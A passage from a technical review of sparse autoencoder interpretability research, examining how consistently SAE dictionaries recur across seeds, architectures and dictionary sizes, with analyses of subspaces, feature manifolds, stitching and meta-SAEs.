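Some of the remainder comes from how Song and colleagues chose their settings. For each kind of SAE, they tried several levels of sparsity and kept the one with the highest agreement, so their 0.82 is close to the best that TopK could do in that setup. The best value, $k=20$, was the smallest they tried on Pythia-160M, so a smaller one might have scored higher. This is a problem for using agreement to choose $k$, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that values below about 200 mix features together in two other models.

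The SAEs also differed in width, in the part of the network they were trained on and, for the 30% figure, in the model. Width may well matter, because Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they widened the dictionary for a single model. But wide dictionaries do not always agree poorly across seeds, as the SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2 2B show. A shortage of training data does not explain the difference, because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens on Pythia-160M as Song and colleagues did.

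Other measurements on the residual stream of Pythia-160M support the higher figure. Nelson and colleagues got 0.81 for TopK with 4,096 latents, and Brzozowski and Chung got 0.80. An average near 0.8 seems typical for moderately wide TopK SAEs on this model, but it doesn't hold for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

### Opposite rankings of TopK and L1

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse. Their L1 SAEs scored 0.47 on Pythia-160M and 0.57 on Gemma-2 2B, far below TopK in both cases. (The preprint of their paper cites Paulo and Belrose's 30% as a result for standard SAEs, but it came from TopK.)

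Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK does worse because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the weights can swap the $k$-th largest latent for the next one, which may create more local optima. This would explain their ranking but not the opposite ranking.

Dead latents could explain part of the conflict, because their vectors match the other run only by chance. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many dead latents, and the histogram of their similarities peaked near zero. If the live latents agreed as well as TopK's, at 0.82, and the dead ones matched at the chance level of 0.15, about half of the dictionary would have to be dead for the average to be 0.47. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports about 20% dead latents in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. At that rate, the live latents would average about 0.56, so dead latents would explain less than a third of the gap.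 The rate could be higher in Song and colleagues' dictionary, which is four times as wide.

The comparisons also used different models. Paulo and Belrose compared architectures on GPT-2, and the ranking may depend on the model. For example, JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M, close to the L1 SAE, and 0.74 on Gemma-2 2B, level with BatchTopK. Both groups varied the initial weights and kept the batch order fixed, so the source of randomness does not explain the difference between their results.

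In the final version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) no longer link the 30% figure to standard SAEs, and they state that TopK is not the best choice for every purpose. To settle the ranking, someone would have to train both kinds of SAE on the same activations, with the same average number of active latents, and report agreement separately for live latents. Until then, neither ranking should guide the choice of SAE for a new model.

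### Similar dictionaries with different codes

Nelson and colleagues measured codes as well as dictionaries, using the same four designs they tested on synthetic data. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M with $k=40$. Overlap is again the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The last column gives the distance between two runs' codes relative to the length of a typical code.

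| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary agreement | Overlap of active latents | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Signed codes | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Signed codes, penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Signed codes, penalty, five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The TopK overlap of 0.40, or about 23 shared latents out of 40, is lower than one would expect from the dictionaries. Most of the latents active on any given token are frequently active ones, which had average similarities of 0.89 or more in Song and colleagues' SAEs. If the same is true here, rare latents can't explain the low overlap, and the two runs often have matching latents that are active in only one of them.

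The disagreement looks less serious when measured by the distance between codes. The 17 or so latents that are active in only one of two TopK runs can account for at most about 12% of a code's squared length. With signed codes, there are about nine such latents, accounting for at most 2%. The runs therefore disagree mostly on the weak latents. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants the main content of an activation. It's a bigger problem for anyone who treats the full list of active latents as an explanation, because two-fifths of the list changes with the seed.

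Signed codes raised both kinds of agreement, but the SAE did slightly worse than TopK on each of four standard tests of SAE quality. One test measures how well researchers can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier by switching off latents, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.33. Nelson and colleagues point out that this test may favour TopK, since setting a latent to zero has a clearer meaning when its coefficients can't be negative.

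The five-step encoder did very well on synthetic data but gave the lowest agreement of the four designs here. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the cause. The matrix that lets latents correct each other has 16.8 million entries, more than twice as many as the rest of the encoder and the dictionary combined, and they trained it on the same 512 million tokens. Alternatively, the better encoder may pick up finer detail in the activations, which the data determine less well. Longer training could help distinguish these explanations, since it should raise agreement if slow optimisation is the problem.

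The results for the vision model DINOv2 were similar. TopK had a dictionary agreement of 0.84 and an overlap of 0.52. Signed codes raised agreement only to 0.86 and left overlap at 0.52. Adding the penalty gave 0.85 and 0.59, and the five-step encoder again had the lowest scores, at 0.81 and 0.36.

### Methods for raising agreement

Some methods make runs agree by limiting what the SAE can learn. This helps only if the limit moves the dictionary closer to the network's features, rather than just making every run converge to the same compromise.

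Gerasimov and colleagues list group bias adaptation, Chen and colleagues' method described earlier, among the methods that improve agreement between runs. One likely reason is that it prevents latents from dying. But researchers have to choose the target densities, which influence what the latents learn, so runs with the same targets could be biased in the same way.

Wang and colleagues introduced ordered SAEs, which require the first few latents alone to reconstruct the activation as well as possible, then a slightly larger group, and so on. Fixing the order can't by itself raise the matched similarity, because matching already ignores order. The benefit must come from breaking ties between dictionaries that would reconstruct equally well with all their latents.

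The tie-breaking can favour the wrong directions. In the earlier example, where 40% of inputs contain only the feature $(1,0)$ and another 40% contain both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the best single vector for reconstruction without a bias is about $(0.85, 0.53)$. A loss on the first latent alone would pull every run towards this vector, so the runs would agree on a mixture of the two features.

Nested groups don't always help, either. Song and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs, which apply a similar idea to a few nested dictionaries of increasing size. On Pythia-160M, these scored 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the BatchTopK SAE they build on. On Gemma-2 2B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.74, respectively.

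Archetypal SAEs, a 2025 design by Fel and colleagues, build each dictionary vector as a weighted average of the centres of clusters of activations, with non-negative weights. A relaxed version lets each vector move a limited distance from that average. The design produced more similar dictionaries across seeds, but Brzozowski and Chung traced the improvement to the starting point. Every run began with the cluster centres as its dictionary, so the runs were identical before training.

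They tested this explanation by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting dictionary. The table shows the matched cosine similarity between runs and, in brackets, the share of variance the SAE explained.

| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 (57%) | 0.80 (94%) |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 (54%) | 0.83 (76%) |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 (57%) | 0.89 (91%) |

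With a shared initialization, plain TopK SAEs agreed more closely across runs than archetypal SAEs and also reconstructed better. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, both kinds started from random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, nearest-neighbour similarity was about 0.83 for TopK and 0.65 for the archetypal SAE, so the constraint slowed convergence. The tests cover only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, with no search for better settings, so the constraint may help elsewhere. They still show that the original comparison did not isolate the constraint's effect.

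Starting from the same initialization is a good way to make results reproducible, as is publishing the trained SAE, but a shared initialization provides no evidence that the data determine the dictionary. It also affects comparisons between layers. The developers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same random seed, so some of the similarity between matching latents in different layers may come from the seed.

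Another approach, by Marks and colleagues, is to train two SAEs side by side and penalise differences between them. This doubles the compute needed for training, and the resulting agreement is no longer independent evidence.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung instead constrain the encoder. If $w_i$ is the encoder weight vector of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its dictionary vector, they require

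$$w_i\cdot d_i=1.$$

A one-pass encoder can satisfy this part of the round-trip condition. To enforce it, they add to a freely trained vector the multiple of $d_i$ that makes the product equal 1.

Aligned SAEs agreed more between runs on Gemma-2 2B, and the difference appeared early in training. They also had almost no dead latents and generally reconstructed better. Alignment has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks among these methods, since the constraint does not require runs to share a starting point and adds no setting to tune. Some of the higher agreement may simply reflect fewer dead latents in the average. The main drawback Brzozowski and Chung found was that aligned SAEs were slightly worse on Gemma at removing misleading correlations when about 110 or fewer latents were active.

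### What disagreement proves

When two runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the network's complete set of features, but how much they missed depends on how many features there are. If the network had exactly as many features as the SAE has latents, and each run found 80% of them, at least 60% would appear in both. Under the same assumption, an overlap of 42% means the runs found at most 71% of the features on average, and an overlap of 30% means at most 65%.

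If the network has many more features than the SAE has latents, there is no such limit. Every latent in both runs could match a real feature, even if the two runs learned different subsets. In the illustration above, 63% of latents had only a 7% chance of recurring. If each run drew these latents uniformly at random from a fixed pool, the pool would contain about 290,000 features, nine times the size of the dictionary. Disagreement on that scale would show that a single SAE is incomplete, but not whether the network has a canonical feature basis.

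Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs don't uncover a universal set of features, and their results support this for the SAEs they trained. They attribute the differences between seeds to local optima in training. If they are right, these differences are weak evidence about whether the best possible dictionary is unique, because the runs may not have reached it.

Some evidence also suggests that researchers often stop training too early to judge how closely dictionaries from different seeds agree. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, by Liu, studied SAEs on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. For TopK SAEs, similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries.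 In Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, agreement between BatchTopK runs was still rising when training ended. The loss curve can therefore flatten before the dictionary has settled, and published figures for disagreement may partly reflect when training stopped. But longer training did not remove the disagreement even in Liu's small model, where similarity stayed well below 1.

Whatever causes the differences between seeds, a researcher who finds no latent for some property in one SAE can't conclude that the network doesn't represent it, because another run might include such a latent. This matters most for safety arguments that rely on listing everything a model represents. Claims about a latent that is present are easier to check, since a second or third run will show whether it recurs.

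## Shared subspaces beneath latents that do not recur

Two training runs are not enough to tell whether a latent missing from one of them is rare across runs or absent from that run by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$. The runs used the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

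### Reappearance probability

A latent's reappearance probability is the fraction of the other 95 runs that contain a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent. It averaged about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its reappearance probability is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the other runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

The values cluster at both ends, with 52% of latents stable and 10% unstable. The other 38% fall in between and must average about 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.75.

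More training does not remove the unstable group. Its share fell at first as the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8%. The share also varies between models. It never exceeded 4.2% in Gemma-2 2B, but was 47% in one Pythia-160M SAE with 65,536 latents.

The kind of SAE matters too, as these results for GPT-2 show:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
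|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several $k$) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

This puts L1 ahead of TopK, as Paulo and Belrose found on the same model. Dead latents would count as unstable, so the L1 SAE must have had very few. It also explains less of the variance than the others, and its runs may match partly because they leave out what they would have differed on.

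### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic explanations of unstable latents tend to describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". The word "substring" occurs in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose explanations more often mention phrases. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100.

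To measure how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen latents from each. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. (By the averages above, this overcompensates, since four unstable latents are active about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent.) Removing unstable latents hardly changed the variance explained, while removing a quarter as many stable ones lowered it substantially. When the researchers put the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2, its next-token loss followed the same pattern.

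The test matches latents by how often they are active but not by how strongly, and stable latents more often have large coefficients, so some of the gap reflects coefficient size. The test also leaves out the middle group, the latents that recur in some runs but not others. Multiplying group sizes by average frequencies gives about 38 active stable latents on a typical token, three unstable ones, and about 23 from the middle group. The least reproducible latents have little effect on GPT-2, but over a third of a typical code consists of latents that another run may lack.

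### A region that every run finds

A latent can fail to recur because the new run missed that part of the activation space, or because it covered the same part with different vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for the second pattern. They first measured the effective rank of each group, a soft count of the dimensions its vectors occupy. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of vectors and $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, it is

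$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

This measure equals $r$ when the vectors spread evenly over $r$ dimensions. For groups of equal size, it was 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents, 59% for the most extreme of them, and about 80% for stable latents. For 768 random vectors, it would be about 81%. Unstable latents are more concentrated than random vectors, but they still occupy about 450 to 500 dimensions.

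The researchers then took the $r$ main directions of the unstable latents in one run and measured how much of the unstable vectors in another run lay in their span. These directions captured nearly as much as the second run's own main directions. They conclude that the runs mostly share a subspace but represent it with different bases.

Subspaces this large overlap regardless of what the SAE has learned. Any two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 232 dimensions, and a random 500-dimensional subspace captures on average $500/768=65\%$ of a vector's squared length. The result for real activations needs a comparison with this $r/768$ baseline, but Gerasimov and colleagues give a random baseline only for their synthetic data.

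The objection weakens the result but does not refute it. If the unstable vectors of two runs had nothing in common, the directions fitted to one run would capture no more than $r/768$ of the other run's vectors, and less than the second run's own directions capture. A nearly equal fit is therefore evidence of a shared region. The effect is modest, however. If the vectors spread evenly over the same 500 dimensions in every run, 250 of those dimensions would capture 50% of another run's vectors, compared with 33% for 250 dimensions chosen at random.

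The runs could also share a region without a free choice of basis if each learned a different subset of a large pool of features, as may have happened in the two-run comparisons. If these were rare features for particular strings of letters, all within the same 500 dimensions, the region would look the same in every run even though each feature had its own definite direction. The explanations about spelling fit this account rather well. More runs could help decide between the two accounts, because they would eventually stop producing new vectors if the pool is limited but would keep producing them if the choice of basis is continuous.

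### A plane of features in synthetic data

To show that a shared subspace can make latents unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across runs than random subspaces are.

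The 0.25 figure is hard to explain by rotation inside the plane. The 0.7 threshold is loose enough that every direction in a plane matches at least one of four evenly spaced vectors. If the runs had spread 20 latents around the plane, or even four, nearly all of them would have counted as recurring. Many of the unstable latents must therefore point partly out of the plane, probably because they mix its features with others. The experiment does show that crowding features into a plane prevents their recovery, but the runs differ by more than their choice of basis for that plane.

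### A circle has no preferred basis

Rotation is a real source of non-uniqueness, and a circle shows it most simply. Suppose a network represents a cyclic quantity, such as hue, by points spread uniformly around a unit circle in some plane. An SAE covers the circle with $m$ latents at equal angles and uses one per input. The mean squared error is

$$\frac12-\frac{m}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{m},$$

or 0.18 for four latents, 0.05 for eight and 0.006 for 24. The angle of the first latent does not appear in the formula. Rotating the whole set leaves the error unchanged, so there are infinitely many equally good dictionaries.

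Allowing two active latents does not determine the rotation either, because every point is then an exact non-negative combination of its two neighbouring latents for any rotation. An L1 penalty does not distinguish between rotations, because the average L1 norm is $\tan(\pi/m)/(\pi/m)$, which depends only on the number of latents.

The freedom to rotate the latents goes away if the points are unevenly spread. If a network represents the seven days of the week as seven separate points on a circle, seven latents with $k=1$ have a single best arrangement, with one latent on each day. Real cyclic features probably lie between these cases, with a best rotation that is only slightly better than the rest.

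Retraining would usually not reveal this ambiguity. If two runs each place eight evenly spaced latents on the uniform circle at a random rotation, every latent is within 22.5 degrees of a counterpart in the other run. The matched cosine similarity averages 0.97, and all eight latents pass the 0.7 threshold. The difference is visible in the codes, because a latent in one run is active on parts of the arcs of two latents in the other.

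Runs visibly disagree on single vectors only when the feature has more dimensions. The next table shows the case where each run covers a $d$-dimensional feature with $2d$ latents, one in each direction along $d$ perpendicular axes chosen at random for that run.

| Dimensions of the feature | Latents | Chance that a latent has a match at cosine 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 90% |
| 4 | 8 | 75% |
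| 8 | 16 | 29% |
| 16 | 32 | 3% |

If some latents almost never recur because the axes of their subspace can be chosen freely, the features behind them must have well over eight dimensions. Latents for circles and other planar features would instead look stable.

### How many latents a curved feature absorbs

The circle's error keeps falling as $m$ grows, so a larger SAE could spend many latents on one curved feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this pays. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce the loss on a feature to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta<\alpha$, the best allocation piles latents onto common features, and the number of features an SAE with $N$ latents covers at all grows only as

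$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. The activation frequencies of public SAEs suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, if latents correspond to features. With $\alpha=0.6$, a dictionary ten times as large would cover only about 4.5 times as many features. The extra latents would go into finer coverings, and the data may not determine how those coverings are rotated.

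The best argument against this outcome comes from the same experiments. When the points varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss stopped improving at about $2d$ latents. The SAEs had apparently settled on a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis. This limits how many latents a feature can absorb, but the axes are still arbitrary if the data are distributed the same way in every direction.

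The evidence from real SAEs is mixed. If 26 or more latents covered one circle, neighbouring latents would have cosine similarities of about 0.97 or higher. In SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found at most about 100 latents with a neighbour that close, and in the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. Dense coverings of circles are therefore rare in that model. In an image classifier, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

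### Several valid dictionaries

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that instability is unsurprising when features are curved, because several bases or coverings can represent the same shape equally well. They studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where days of the week form a circle, years a helix, and temperatures a curve. Moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shapes have some role in its computation.

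An SAE could represent a shape with a small fixed group of latents that spans its subspace, or with latents that each respond to one part of the shape. The SAEs did something in between. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well after their number exceeded the dimension of its subspace, and many latents responded to overlapping parts of the shape.

The paper also proves that an SAE must represent a feature compactly if $d$ of its latents exactly span the feature's $d$-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small and the coherence of the dictionary is below $1/(2d-1)$. SAEs with non-negative codes cannot meet these conditions for a circle centred on the origin. Non-negative combinations of two latents cover only the wedge between them, so the circle needs at least three latents in its plane. Among any three vectors in a plane, some pair has an absolute cosine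 of at least 0.5, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 1/3 for $d = 2$.

Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs with different architectures and found that their dictionary vectors aligned only weakly, as did their codes on random text. On inputs from a single shape, the codes aligned strongly. Accurate reconstruction alone produces some of this strong alignment, because a code that can be used to rebuild a circle must contain the circle's geometry in some form. The comparison does not directly explain differences between seeds of the same architecture.

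### Uniqueness for subspaces

If features occupy subspaces, the classical question needs a different answer. Divide the dictionary into blocks $B_1,\dots,B_G$, one for each feature, with codes $z_1,\dots,z_G$. For any invertible matrices $R_g$,

$$\sum_g B_g z_g=\sum_g (B_gR_g)(R_g^{-1}z_g).$$

When a feature is present, all the coordinates in its block are normally nonzero, so with signed codes, changing the basis within a block does not make the code less sparse. The spark condition can hold, but the requirement on the data fails because no input activates one latent of a block without the others. The data can still determine the span of each block $B_g$, and therefore the projection onto that span, which is the same for every basis.

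*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise predicts that in SAEs, initialization and regularization should determine whether runs agree on single directions within a recurring subspace, but have less effect on whether they agree on the subspace itself. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds this idea into the SAE by turning whole blocks of latents on or off together. It proves that if each input contains a single feature and the blocks are wide enough, every dictionary that minimises the expected loss recovers each feature's subspace. The guarantee does not apply to real activations, which combine many features.

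### Tests on small groups of latents

Comparing small subspaces avoids the problem of automatic overlap. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did this for a model that predicts protein structures, in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. Five latents that respond to known functional sites in proteins, such as zinc-binding sites, recurred poorly across three seeds. For each latent, Jedryszek and Crook took a group of up to eight latents that tended to be active together and compared the groups' spans across seeds, using the average squared cosine of the angles between them.

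The overlap was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that identify single amino acids. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces of the 384-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.02. The overlap is therefore above chance, but far too small for these latents to be different bases of one shared subspace. Besides the small sample, the main weakness is that Jedryszek and Crook chose the groups by searching for latents that are active together. Latents that cover separate stretches of a curve rarely are, so the search would miss them.

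Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how crowded each latent is by its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. On Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time, which goes against the intuition that crowded regions leave more freedom.

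Crowding could produce this result artificially, since every latent in a densely covered plane has a match under any rotation. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents are active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, and for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. If the latents covered a circle and the rotation were random, the second-best match would share about a quarter of a latent's arc on average. So most stable latents have individual counterparts, and few can belong to arbitrarily rotated coverings. But the check covered only stable latents, and the argument about shared subspaces mainly concerns unstable ones.

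### Dictionaries built from latents that recur

Researchers can use many runs to select the latents that recur, whatever the cause of instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, dropping any that had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool. They then chose the 16,384 remaining latents with the highest reappearance probabilities and tuned the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary of the least recurrent latents did worse than a randomly initialized SAE trained on the same number of tokens.

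The pooled dictionary scored slightly higher than a standard one on explanation quality (0.85 against 0.82) and on predicting labelled concepts from one latent (0.67 against 0.66). It scored slightly lower on two tests that involve switching latents off. The pooled dictionary looks like a good choice for someone who wants labels that will carry over to another run, although it requires training several SAEs.

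The selection does not give a complete set of reproducible latents. A single run has only about 8,600 stable latents, so the selection has to fill the remaining places with less stable ones. In one case, the least recurrent latents it included had a reappearance probability of about 0.3, and tuning moved some latents towards directions that recur even less often but evidently help reconstruction.

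## Dictionaries of different sizes and latents that decompose

Retraining with new seeds compares dictionaries of a single size chosen by the researcher. A canonical feature basis should also not depend on that choice. A dictionary that is too small should contain a subset of the features, and enlarging a dictionary that already contains all of them should add no new ones. Two dictionaries of the same size could match perfectly without meeting either condition.

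### Stitching latents into a smaller dictionary

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two public SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In their stitching test, they inserted a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

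Suppose the smaller SAE leaves a residual $r$, and the inserted latent adds $z\,d$ to the reconstruction. The squared error changes by

$$\|r-zd\|^2-\|r\|^2=z^2-2z\langle r,d\rangle.$$

If the smaller SAE already reconstructs everything along $d$, then $\langle r,d\rangle=0$ and the error rises by $z^2$, because the same content is now counted twice. If it misses the latent's contribution entirely, the error falls by $z^2$. The error doesn't change if exactly half of the contribution was missing.

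On GPT-2, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every vector in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error. Leask and colleagues call these novel latents. The other latents, which they call reconstruction latents, usually increased the error and rework information the smaller SAE already captured. On Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

A reconstruction latent has to replace its counterparts instead of joining them, so the researchers swapped whole groups of similar latents. They gradually turned the 768-latent SAE into the 1,536-latent one by adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups, and continued this way up to 12,288 latents. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

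One novel latent in the 1,536-latent SAE responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error exceeds the larger one's by 0.48 where this latent is inactive and by 0.77 where it is active. Inserting all the novel latents into the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, more than half of the 18% gap between the two SAEs. The smaller dictionary therefore lacks some directions altogether, besides having imprecise versions of others.

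The error kept falling up to the largest dictionary size, from 2.72 to 1.14 over the series. The last doubling still reduced it by 6%, with about the same number of latents active. This continued improvement matters more than whether 768 latents are enough, which nobody would expect.

A dictionary can give unique codes without being complete. If the smallest SAE's 768 vectors are linearly independent, every activation in the 768-dimensional space has exactly one code, whatever $k$ is, but the dictionary still has no vector for "make sure".

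### Feature splitting

At the first doubling, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents (43%) were novel. If doubling only added features, at least half would have been. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a third as the usual share of novel latents. The rest of the added capacity reworks existing latents. Retraining alone doesn't explain this, because 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size.

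Some of the reworking is feature splitting. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily" in an SAE with 300 latents. The matching latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes yes-or-no features that split into many latents with no clear interpretation.

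A latent can also count as novel under the cosine threshold without representing anything new. For example, an equal mixture of three perpendicular latents would count as novel because its cosine with each is only 0.58. A latent that merely covers a curved feature more finely might also count. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

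### Decomposing the dictionary vectors

Some reconstruction latents resemble several latents in the smaller dictionary at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active, so a sparsity penalty favours these nine if the dictionary is large enough.

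To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the dictionary vectors of another SAE. They applied it to the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active per dictionary vector, and explained 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors.

The vector of a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A smaller SAE could represent a mention of Einstein by activating several of these general latents, while the larger one activates a single latent. Whether "Einstein" is a single unit therefore depends on dictionary size, which is evidence against the latents being atomic.

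Two further results support this reading. Given only the explanations of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' vectors with the closest vectors from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the fit worsened only slightly.

But the reconstructions were already approximate, since an explained variance of 55% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.74 between a typical vector and its reconstruction. Apart from the capital E, the parts listed for Einstein would describe Max Planck nearly as well, and the unexplained remainder may distinguish the two.

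### How much a decomposition proves

A meta-SAE will find some sparse decomposition of almost any set of vectors, and Leask and colleagues report no control with random vectors. The meta-SAE would probably explain less than 55% of the variance in such a control. It uses about 2 million numbers to fit 37.7 million, and a rough estimate that also counts the choice of active meta-latents puts the variance explained for random vectors at 10–15%.

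Clustering is a more plausible alternative. There are 21 latents for every meta-latent. If the dictionary consisted of families of 21 variants, each with a cosine of 0.74 to the centre of its family, one meta-latent per vector would explain 55% of the variance even though no latent combined several concepts. The multiple-choice test doesn't rule this out, since one relevant meta-latent is often enough to pick Einstein out from four random alternatives. A better control would use artificial vectors with the same clusters but no combinations.

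The way a vector decomposes also may not match how the network uses it. Suppose the Einstein vector is the sum of perpendicular vectors for "scientist", "German" and "famous". A linear layer's response to this vector is the sum of its responses to the three parts. But a ReLU neuron with weight 1 on each part and a bias of −2.5 is active when all three are present at full strength and inactive when any one is missing. If the network contains such neurons, it uses Einstein as a single feature even though the vector decomposes. One could test this by removing the "German" part from mentions of Einstein and checking whether only answers about nationality change.

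Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, grants that "Einstein" may be a good use of a dictionary entry, but tries to make latents less decomposable in general. The method trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalises dictionary vectors that the meta-SAE reconstructs easily. On GPT-2 Large, Levinson reports 7.5% less correlation between latents' activity, slightly better automatic explanations and a 9.3% higher reconstruction error. However, the reduction in correlation is only about 2% when measured against the average of four other ordinary SAEs in the paper. The strongest penalty increased the correlation, which Levinson attributes to forcing vectors apart when they share real structure. Resistance to decomposition by a meta-SAE is therefore a doubtful measure of whether a latent is atomic.

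### Choosing a size by description length

A further criterion might still pick out one dictionary size as right. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) suggests defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", meaning the dictionary and codes that take the least information to write down. A larger dictionary takes more information, but sparser codes take less. In synthetic data, the curve of error against total information turned back sharply where the dictionary had the true number of features. Anthropic's researchers thought a similar "bounce" in real data would be significant evidence of real features.

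Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to SAEs. With $B$ bits per coefficient, a code takes at most about

$$k\,(B+\log_2 m)$$

bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, $k=65$ and $B=7$, this is 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one vector for every possible 128-token input. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its cost at 13,993 bits, but they multiplied the two terms in the bracket. Adding them gives 2,006, so the SAE's advantage is much smaller than it looks, and the SAE is the only one of the three that loses information.

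The formula's penalty for dictionary size is small. Doubling $m$ adds one bit per active latent, or 44 bits for the largest GPT-2 SAE in the stitching experiments. At equal error, doubling still lowers the total bit count if it reduces the number of active latents by two. Storing the dictionary at 16 bits per entry adds only about 4 bits per training token.

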